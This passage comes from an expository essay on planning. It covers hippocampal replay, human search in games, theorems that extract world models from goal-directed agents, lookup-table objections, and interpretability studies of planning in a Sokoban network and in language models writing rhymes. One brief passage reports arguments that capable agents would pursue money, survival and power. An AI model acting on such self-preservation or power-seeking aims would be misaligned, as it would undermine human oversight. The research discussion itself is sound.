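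Another kind of activity, called *replay*, is more closely related to what the animal does next. It occurs mostly when an animal is still or asleep, and runs through a path much faster than the animal could travel it. *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) reports recordings of place cells in four rats in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. One well, in a new position each day, reliably supplied chocolate. Before the rats set off for it, their place cells often ran through a path that ended there. These sequences averaged about 104 milliseconds and matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true even when the rat had never gone to that well from its present position, so the sequences couldn't simply be replays of an earlier trip.

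But a rat that has already decided where to go might also replay its route. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a task in which rats had to avoid a shock. Most replay happened while they waited at the reward site between trials, and very little happened at the point where they chose. In *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Pfeiffer (2018) allows that replay may guide behaviour or may be an incidental result of how the network is already connected.

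### Does the activity guide the choice?

If animals choose by simulation, the simulated paths should come before the choice and change with what the animal knows and wants. Interfering with the simulation should change what the animal does. The best test would alter a single imagined future. For example, if experimenters could make a rat imagine a shock at the end of the left path, without changing what it imagines on the right path, a rat that chooses by simulation should go right.

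In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026), rats had to remember which of six wells held food that day. Some started from different places and had to use a mental map of the room, while others started from the same place and could repeat a movement. Before the map-using rats set off, many of the active cells in one part of their hippocampus represented wells, and cells for the correct well were more active before correct choices. Switching off this part before the rats set off caused mistakes in the map-using rats but didn't affect those that could repeat a movement. Activity in the hippocampus therefore matters for choosing a destination on a map. But switching off a whole region disrupts everything it does, and the rats might have needed it to remember where the food was without comparing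 any futures.

Researchers can detect sequences of human brain activity that represent possible future states. Kuperwajs and colleagues report gaps of 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated steps in fast replay. They also describe a slower process, taking about 800 milliseconds per state, which they think is closer to what planning feels like. *Consolidation of Sequential Planning* describes an experiment that linked step-by-step simulation to flexible choices and located the simulation near the hippocampus. When the participants returned a week later, they planned better and showed stronger signs of simulation in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers don't yet know whether the fast and slow processes do different jobs.

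Some of this activity does seem to depend on how useful planning is. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible future paths before choices where planning helped more. After people saw the result, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often, which would help to preserve memories. Replay may serve both planning and memory, at different times.

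Replay may also serve kinds of search that aren't planning. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex*, recorded from inside the brains of 28 people with epilepsy as they worked out how building blocks fitted together. Replay arranged the blocks into candidate sequences, and stronger replay was associated with more efficient reasoning. But working out the structure of an object is more like solving a Sudoku than deciding what to do, so replay alone doesn't show that someone is imagining the results of their actions.

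### How people avoid most futures

The speeds of these processes limit how much anyone could simulate. Running through the robot's 27 three-step futures one at a time would take over a minute at 800 milliseconds per step, and about three seconds at 40 milliseconds. Most decisions in life offer more than three options.

One way people save time is by *pruning*, or abandoning a branch before reaching its end. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which each move brings a gain or a loss, and the best route sometimes starts with a large loss. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains 20 twice. The first is worth 70 and the second 40, but someone who abandons the first route on seeing the large loss will choose the second. In this task, people plan several branches but prune the unpromising ones.

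People also limit how far ahead they look. In another experiment, discs of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen, and participants had to trace a path through the largest ones. Their movements fitted a model that plans several steps ahead. When they had to limit their planning, they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, but they didn't become less precise about the steps they did consider.

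People may also combine planning with habit, much as a program can add stored Q-values to the end of a short simulation. In this *plan-until-habit* scheme, a chess player might look three moves ahead and then judge the position by how such positions usually turn out. It can explain why people don't look as far ahead under time pressure and why they rely more on habit as they gain experience.

The planner also has to decide when to keep thinking. More simulation is useful only if it could change the choice and the likely improvement is worth the time. If one job pays much more than another and nothing about the second could make up for the difference, there is no point in imagining a year in each. In large trees, calculations suggest that following a few options a long way is usually better than following many a short way. People can also make the tree smaller before they start by ignoring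 irrelevant details or dividing the task into parts.

### Four-in-a-row and chess

Most of these experiments used small tasks that people learned in a few minutes, so their results may not apply to harder problems. Researchers have therefore used four-in-a-row, a larger version of noughts and crosses played on a board of four rows and nine columns. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ positions in which play can continue, far too many for anyone to search exhaustively.

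The model that researchers use to predict people's moves scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then looks ahead from the most promising moves and prunes the poor ones. It also leaves out some patterns at random, so it makes mistakes like a person's. When researchers fitted the model to players of different strengths, they found that experts looked further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. This is good evidence that planning contributes to skill, although the depth of planning is estimated from the model, not observed directly. Researchers have since trained a neural network to predict people's moves and used it to find habits that the model had missed, including a bias in how people open the game.

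The evidence from chess is more divided. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference between stronger and weaker players in how they searched. The stronger players did remember positions better, and later work suggested that they recognise familiar groups of pieces. Some psychologists concluded that experts are better mainly because they recognise more. But other experiments found that time pressure, or having to count backwards while playing, harmed experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts also gain more from searching.

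Researchers studied when players stop to think in more than 12 million online chess games. They used a chess program to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players spent more time on positions where deeper search would help more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. That fits the idea that people plan when it is worth the effort. But Kuperwajs and colleagues say there is still no detailed theory of how people plan in chess.

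### What the evidence supports

Prediction is the best-supported part of the simulate-and-select definition. Rats and people can change what they do when the value of a result changes, and people use their knowledge of where a choice leads even when a reward favors a different choice. It is also fairly clear that brains run through possible paths, but less clear how often this determines what the animal does.

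There is some evidence that people compare whole futures. In one task that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, people chose their way through a small tree of items they had ranked beforehand. Their choices fitted a model in which all the paths compete, with noisy evidence building up for each until one is chosen. But in larger problems, people leave most futures unexamined and judge many of the others by habit, so a definition that required finding the action with the highest expected value would exclude most human planning.

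## Does reaching many different goals prove that a system plans?

The two-step task was easy for the simulated learners that Akam and colleagues used to imitate planning, because its goal never changes. A learner that only follows cues would fail if the experimenter set a new goal, so one way to make the test harder is to set many different goals. A robot that can only enter the vault may be repeating stored steps, but one that can also lock up afterwards, return the key or ring the owner first, in whatever order someone requests, seems to need some knowledge of what its actions do.

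In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out how its world behaves by looking at the actions it picks. Whether such an agent also plans depends on whether "planning" refers to what a system achieves or to how it achieves it.

### The agent in the theorem

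The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change and every state can be reached from every other. The vault robot's world would qualify if the robot could leave the vault, shut the door and hang the key up again, but not if the key could break permanently. The agent always sees the full state, and its goal and everything that has happened so far determine which action it picks.

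Each goal, written in temporal logic, is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate $\delta$. A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* is one whose policy $\pi$ satisfies

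$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

for every goal $\psi$ up to some depth $n$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal nine times in ten and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 81 times in a hundred. The definition requires competence, but it places no conditions on how the agent works or how its engineers trained it.

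### Getting probabilities out of the agent

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's gripper takes a key successfully four times in five, and we want to learn this rate without testing the gripper. We give the robot a red button and a blue button. Its goal is *either* to press red first and then succeed in at most $r$ of the next ten attempts to take the key, *or* to press blue first and then succeed in more than $r$. (The robot hangs the key up again after each success.) The robot can't influence how often the gripper slips, so its choice of button is a bet on whether it will succeed more than $r$ times.

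| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | blue |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | blue |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | red |

A robot that always makes the better bet switches to red when $r$ reaches 8, the median number of successes, so we estimate the gripper's success rate as 8/10. The switch shows only that the rate lies between about 0.74 and 0.84, but a goal with more attempts would narrow the range. The estimate is less precise for a less reliable robot. With $\delta = 0.4$, the robot could still press blue at $r = 8$, because 0.376 is just over 60 per cent of 0.624, and our estimate would then be 0.9.

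Repeating this for every action and every pair of states gives a complete set of transition probabilities, which is a world model. If the true probability of a transition is $P$ and the estimate is $\hat{P}$, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error bound is about 0.22 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for more frequent failure. An agent that achieves goals of depth 101 only a tenth as often as an optimal agent has a bound of 0.22, the same as an optimal agent at depth 11. But the bound doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned much about rare transitions. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself.

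Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Agents with one step or one goal

The bound is uninformative at depth 1, where $n - 1$ is zero, and no other method would do better. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, where the goal has to hold right after the first action, no method can use its choices to put any limits on the transition probabilities. To open a door in one step, a robot has to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether that action works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. The odds start to matter when the robot has to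 compare one series of attempts with another.

An agent that looks far ahead but has only one goal falls in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much the best policy for a single reward function reveals. Suppose we know only that a world has four states and three actions, like the robot's, and treat all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. There are $3^4 = 81$ policies that assign one action to each state. If rewards depend only on the state, and some states are better than others, each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out 80 of the 81 shares, and in general it provides

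$$|\mathcal{S}| \log_2 |\mathcal{A}| \text{ bits}$$

of information, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. For the robot this is about 6.3 bits. Describing its world fully would take 36 separate probabilities, so most of the world remains unknown. Many goals reveal much more than one because each new bet can narrow down the same probability further.

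### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent never acts at random and always knows what state it is in. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but this involved a tradeoff.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that chose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin would achieve the either-or goal exactly half the time, whatever the odds. Since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, the robot's failure rate relative to the best policy is never above one half on these goals, and the questioner learns nothing from its choices. A robot with a failure rate below one half has to favour the better button whenever the odds are lopsided enough, so the questioner can look for the point where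 its preference changes. The estimate is less precise than before, and for a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the bound rises from 0.07 to about 0.11 for an agent with no failures and to about 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

Cifuentes also proved that the same bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. A blind robot can still bet on the right button and then move at random. Because there is no deadline, it will eventually make its ten attempts to take the key, and its gripper will work as often as a careful robot's. It can achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals concern what happens rather than what the robot observes. If the goals were about observations, a blind robot could do perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if there were a penalty for taking too long, because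 moving at random would no longer be good enough.

This makes it hard to infer planning from the theorem. The goals that reveal the world model require only one well-chosen button press, after which acting at random works as well as any plan. They test whether the agent's first choice reflects the odds, and Cifuentes notes that the only reasoning they require is the arithmetic behind that choice. An agent that handled every goal of the same depth would need to do much more, but the proof doesn't use its other abilities.

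Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work better for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the robot can bet either that the gripper will fail at its next attempt or that it will succeed $r$ times in a row. The chance of one failure is 0.2, the chance of seven successes in a row is 0.21, and the chance of eight is 0.17. A perfect robot therefore switches to betting on failure when $r$ reaches eight, which implies that the gripper's success rate is between about 0.80 and 0.81. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem, and the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

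### A table with every answer

Now suppose the robot chooses actions only by looking them up in an enormous table, which lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. Programmers often use small lookup tables. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of storing all 10,000 products of two numbers up to 100 instead of multiplying. The robot's table is much larger but works the same way.

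This robot meets the definition of a bounded goal-conditioned agent, with a failure rate of zero. The method described above would extract an accurate world model from it, because the method uses only the robot's choices. Yet the robot doesn't run a model forward or compare futures. The table reflects the gripper's success rate only in that its entries change from "blue" to "red" at $r = 8$.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say the theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects more sharply to an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that cope with changes in their environment. According to this post, a system has a world model only if one part of it represents the world and the rest of the system uses that part. A model extracted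 from behaviour also depends on which variables the questioner picks. Questioning the same person about diet and life expectancy, or about sodium intake and stiff arteries, could produce two different models, and neither need match how that person thinks. The objection applies to the later theorem too, since the questioner also supplies its list of states.

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table in the early 1980s to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation of limited length. It would pass as an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because all the thinking had gone into writing the replies. Similarly, if engineers filled in the robot's table by simulating the results of each action, planning did take place, but before the robot had a goal. This fits the earlier conclusion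 that a choice is planned to the extent that it depends on predictions made for that choice.

### How broad is a planner?

Kokotajlo and Kumar would not exclude the table, because they count some rules of thumb as planning and allow that a planner might consist entirely of such rules. They want to explain why agents with very different goals would all want money, knowledge and survival. They argue that all three are ways to get more or better planning done toward the agent's own goal. In their view, even looking up from a phone while walking is a way to get better planning done, because the walker will then know where the door handle is and can plan how to grab it.

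Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that someone could write the best policy for a goal as a table. A table can't get better at planning, yet its actions would still tend to keep the agent alive and gain it power. An explanation based on better planning therefore seems to leave this agent out. Another reader replied that, on such a broad definition, anything that acts like a planner is a planner. The table could "improve its planning" by taking actions that help it reach the goal an observer would attribute to it. On this view, whether a system plans depends on what it computes, not on which algorithm it uses.

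The reply is consistent, but it means that any two systems that produce the same output are planning equally, so it no longer matters whether one of them imagined anything. Kokotajlo and Kumar concede that their claim may look trivially true because they define its terms so broadly, but they defend it as a useful way to think about agency. It may well help predict what capable agents will do, though it doesn't help much in explaining what planning is.

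Their own text also suggests a narrower view. They expect a system to become more brittle as rules of thumb replace parts of the imagining and comparing. So they recognise a difference between a system that plans and one that imitates planning, which appears when the environment changes.

### Why nobody could build the table

Based on the counts in Cifuentes, a world with only four states and three actions has more than $10^{72}$ goals of depth ten, even if each goal offers at most two alternatives. A lookup table would need entries for all of these goals and for every possible history. So in practice, a system that handles a wide range of goals isn't a plain lookup table.

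*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) makes this precise. No finite number of tests can exclude a table, because a table could contain exactly the answers tested. But it has to store all of them, so it grows with the number of tests, while a program that works out the answers stays the same size. For $N$ tests in which all the inputs and outputs are different, even the most compressed table takes up at least

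$$2N \log_2 (2N) \text{ bits}.$$

If a program is 10,000 bits long and gives just over 500 correct answers of this kind, it can't be only a table.

However, a system that reaches many different goals could still be something other than a planner. Alex Altair gives the example of a maze without loops. A robot that keeps one hand on the left wall will get out of every such maze by following a one-line rule, without any information about where the exit is. Similarly, an agent that uses the successor representation to store where several policies lead can respond sensibly to many new rewards without simulating anything. Ruling out a lookup table still leaves a wide range of programs, from simple rules to planners, and many real programs combine calculation with stored answers.

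### The agent-like structure problem

Researchers in agent foundations have tried to narrow this range. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and John Wentworth developed this question into the *agent-like structure problem*. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) begins with a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states. He hopes to prove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a proof, falling to zero over about a year.

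Wentworth requires the search process and the world model to be separate parts of the system. The search process must receive a problem and return a solution, with no other contact with the rest of the system. The world model must take in observations and be available for the search to consult. A proof that the system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts "gets no credit", and neither does a proof that works only in worlds without hidden facts. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has both limitations, so it does not meet his standards.

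Unlike the simulate-and-select definition, Wentworth's idea of search doesn't require listing actions and evaluating their results, which he calls brute-force search, so a regression planner or a SAT planner would qualify. But it does require the parts to be separate, and Alex Flint doubted that they have to be. In reply to Wentworth, he described an agent that starts with some plan and improves it by repeating three steps. It draws possible world models at random, scores each one by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, with better-fitting models counting for more. The agent's overall picture of the world isn't stored anywhere in its memory, yet in the long run this process should lead to the same plan as building one good model first, though it may take more computing.

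I would still say that Flint's agent plans, because it uses each model's predictions to improve its plan. The simulate-and-select definition requires predictions that influence the choice, but they don't have to come from a single identifiable component.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) proposes a structure much closer to the definition, with a world model, a planning module that identifies possible actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to choose among them. To exclude tables, Altair suggests limiting the program's length or testing it in environments for which a table would have no entries. He hopes to show that as programs have to perform better for longer with less code, the ones that remain have more of this structure. If the limit on length is too strict, though, no program will perform well. Altair says this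 isn't yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms still need definitions, and that he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

Later results concern information and not structure. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about reducing entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a computer picks a five-digit string of zeros and ones at random. A player then enters a string, and if the two match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who can't see the computer's string can reduce the uncertainty about the output only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the whole string can always match it and leave no uncertainty at all. In general,

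$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A),$$

where $\Delta H$ is the reduction in entropy, $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most that anyone could achieve without looking, and $I(X;A)$ is the information that the action carries about the initial state. Doing better than a blind player therefore takes at least as much information as the improvement. But noise-cancelling headphones also satisfy this condition. They pick up the incoming sound and produce its opposite, and nobody would say that they plan. Having such information is probably necessary for a world model, but it isn't sufficient.

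The 2026 papers by Harwood and colleagues and by Cifuentes came out of the same research effort and also measure what an observer can learn from an agent's choices. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form of an internal model. The strongest informal argument for internal structure is about memory. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* argues that stored responses work only if new situations are similar enough to old ones. In a world with too much variety, a system with limited memory has to work out what situation it is in. The post doesn't conclude that the system must also search, because once it knows its situation, it might calculate the right action directly.

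### Behavioural and mechanistic readings

There are thus two ways to read the claim that planning is choosing actions by their predicted results. On a *behavioural* reading, a system plans if it behaves like a system that chooses this way. On a *mechanistic* reading, it plans only if its internal predictions help determine what it chooses.

| System | Behavioural reading | Mechanistic reading |
|---|---|---|
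| Robot that simulates 27 futures | plans | plans |
| Table with every right action | plans | doesn't plan |
| Robot that follows the left wall | plans, if only mazes count | doesn't plan |
| Flint's agent | plans | plans |
| Robot that simulates with a badly wrong model | may not plan | plans badly |

The last row is a problem for a behavioural reading that depends on success, because the maze programs that never found the new shortcut were still planning. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that an agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. The same method then recovers what the agent believes about the world, true or false. But this assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it, which the behavioural reading was supposed to avoid assuming.

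Whether the left-wall robot acts like a planner depends on which environments and goals we include, and its behaviour doesn't settle which ones we should. If the only goal is to reach the exit, the robot does as well as a planner in mazes without loops. It may do worse if the maze has loops or if it must also avoid a red corridor. As we add goals, fewer systems can match a planner without planning, so reaching many different goals is good evidence that a system knows a lot about its world. It is weaker evidence that the system plans, because a system can reach many goals by using stored knowledge without simulation.

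The mechanistic reading is therefore better, although it is harder to apply. The distinction also matters in practice, because a robot that simulates and a robot that has stored the answers may perform identically on thousands of goals and still respond differently when the owner changes the lock.

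## How can one tell whether a neural network plans?

An engineer can read the vault robot's program to find out whether it simulates futures or looks up stored answers. Neural networks are harder to examine because nobody writes out the steps they follow. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network does its task well, and its designers may not know how it does so. While the network runs, it produces more numbers, called activations. Researchers looking for plans try to predict the network's future actions from its activations, then change the activations to see whether the network acts differently.

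### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and four colleagues used this method on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network was model-free and had no built-in search program. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

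A neural network could appear to plan by using a large collection of rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. This is close to defining planning as imagining futures and choosing actions toward a goal, but it allows any method of prediction, with or without a separate world model.

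To test the first condition, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict one fact from the network's activations. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the grid in each of its three layers. One probe used a square's numbers to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. In the second layer, the box probe's predictions of "up" were right 91 per cent of the time, and it identified 92 per cent of the squares that a box would next leave upwards. A comparison probe given only the contents of the square identified none of them.

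Together, the predictions form trails of arrows from boxes to targets. These trails resemble a policy for one level, with rules like "if a box is on this square, push it right", more than a list of steps. Bush and colleagues also looked for a list, using probes to predict the network's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than a comparison probe.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it comes from selected examples rather than measurements. In some levels the arrows first traced a short route that couldn't work and then shifted to a longer one, and in others the network changed which box it would push to which target. These changes are what we would expect to see if the network were evaluating its plans.

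### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe for some class $k$, such as "a box will leave this square to the right", multiplies the activations $g$ by a set of weights $w_k$ and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more strongly the probe predicts that class. Adding the weights to the activations always raises the total:

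$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

If the network uses the same information as the probe, it should now act as if it were going to push a box to the right.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the network then solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

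| Success rate of the edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, so the fair baseline is their success rate, not zero. The difference is still large, which is good evidence that the network acts on the plan.

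A planner should also benefit from time to think. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves at the start of a level, its plan became more accurate and it solved more of the difficult levels. This benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans did. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six idle moves raised a similar network's success rate by 4.7 per cent (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Without the idle moves, the network tended to push its first box onto a target about four moves too early in levels where this could block the others. It had also learned to gain time by itself, sometimes walking in circles early in a level, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it circled.

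The network builds its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several routes at once. This resembles search from both ends, although nobody programmed the network to search.

### Do the routes compete?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. Search in this sense is the strict form of the simulate-and-select definition. They were confident that the network had a plan, but concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search this way. They couldn't find a value for each plan in its activations, or any sign that it held two plans at once.

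Four of the same researchers found competing routes a year later. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training. They identified groups of activations, called path channels, that represent movement in a given direction from each square. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 remaining channels.

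Other weights extend a route one square at a time. They encode where a box ends up when it moves in a given direction, so they form part of a world model. When a route runs into a wall, its activation there becomes negative, and the negative value spreads back along the route and erases it. This is better evidence of evaluation than the earlier examples because it shows how a predicted obstacle removes a plan.

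The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one starting downwards and the other to the right. The network's representations of both routes were active at first, but then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. The network therefore had more than one candidate and a mechanism for choosing between them.

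However, a route's strength isn't an estimate of how much reward it would bring. Each move slightly reduces the reward, but the activations don't become weaker for longer routes. The network usually takes a short route because that route connects the box to the target sooner and so has a head start. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

A race like this can still count as choosing by prediction, because a route gains its advantage by reaching the target on the network's internal map. People's choices in one of the experiments on human planning also fitted a model in which paths compete until one wins. The Sokoban player meets the looser form of the definition, but it doesn't score whole futures and choose the best one.

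### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could still plan by settling on a later word and then choosing the words that lead up to it. This is called *latent planning* when it happens in the model's activations and isn't written out in the text.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of the second line has to rhyme and also make sense. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised this line, leaving the rhyme until the end. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to occur with one idea, such as a particular word.)

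When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The phrase "like a starving" also disappeared, so the planned word had affected the words leading up to it. By inserting a feature for "green", the researchers could make the model end its line with "green", even though it didn't rhyme.

This evidence is strong, but it covers only a few lines of verse. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that it comes from a small number of examples and one model whose internals outsiders can't examine. Several groups have since tried similar experiments on open models, which anyone can download and study.

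### Forward and backward planning

Reading a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos doesn't require planning.

They set two conditions. The first, *forward planning*, requires the model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later than the next token. The second, *backward planning*, requires the same representation to cause the model to write something that prepares for that word or concept. (These terms don't mean the same as forward and backward search.) Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas",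 and this may cause it to write "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But it would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", and it can't reliably choose "an" without anticipating the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tried this on Qwen-3 models with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

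The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they could work out the answer. In a similar test, a model had to work out that one dog was left and write "there is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

The larger models had features for the planned noun. Switching these off made "an" less likely where the model had got it right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had got it wrong. The second change worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

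When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun's features while holding all other features fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker than when the other features could change too. The "accountant" feature must therefore make "an" more likely largely through intermediate features, such as those for choosing an article, rather than directly because the two words go together.

In couplets, the same models planned further ahead but did little to prepare for the rhyme. The largest rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if a matching vowel was enough. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models showed forward planning by ending the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words in between also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models mostly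 began the second line with little planning and drew on the rhyme features from the first line as they neared the end.

In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models had features for a specific word such as "night" shortly before writing a phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen regard this as a possible early form of planning over a few words.

### Planning in twenty-three models

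Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found signs of implicit planning, their term for latent planning, in all of them.

Their method doesn't require finding individual features. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference:

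$$v_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_2 - \bar{h}_1).$$

Here $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_2$ are the two averages. Adding $v_{1 \to 2}$ to the activations at just one token usually changed the rhyme of the next line. For instance, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

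To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. If the model had shaped "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead to "trick", it should now supply a word with that rhyme more often than chance. All the models did. This could also happen without planning, because a line about birds leads naturally to "sing" whatever the writer intended. But the results were about as good for steered lines, where the first line stayed the same and only the intended rhyme changed.

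They also steered models between nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and the choice of "a" or "an" changed to match in all 23 models. This test is easier than Hanna and Ameisen's, which required the model to choose "an" correctly without steering. A small model may change its article when researchers amplify a noun but otherwise write "a" nearly every time.

### Where is the plan?

Steering at the last word of the first line has a further problem. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so altering its activations may be much like altering the word itself. A model that hadn't planned anything, and attended to "fright" only when it had to produce a rhyme, would respond the same way.

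Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, avoided this problem by also testing the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to store its plan. They used 14 models from three families, including one with 70 billion parameters. In the larger models of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright".

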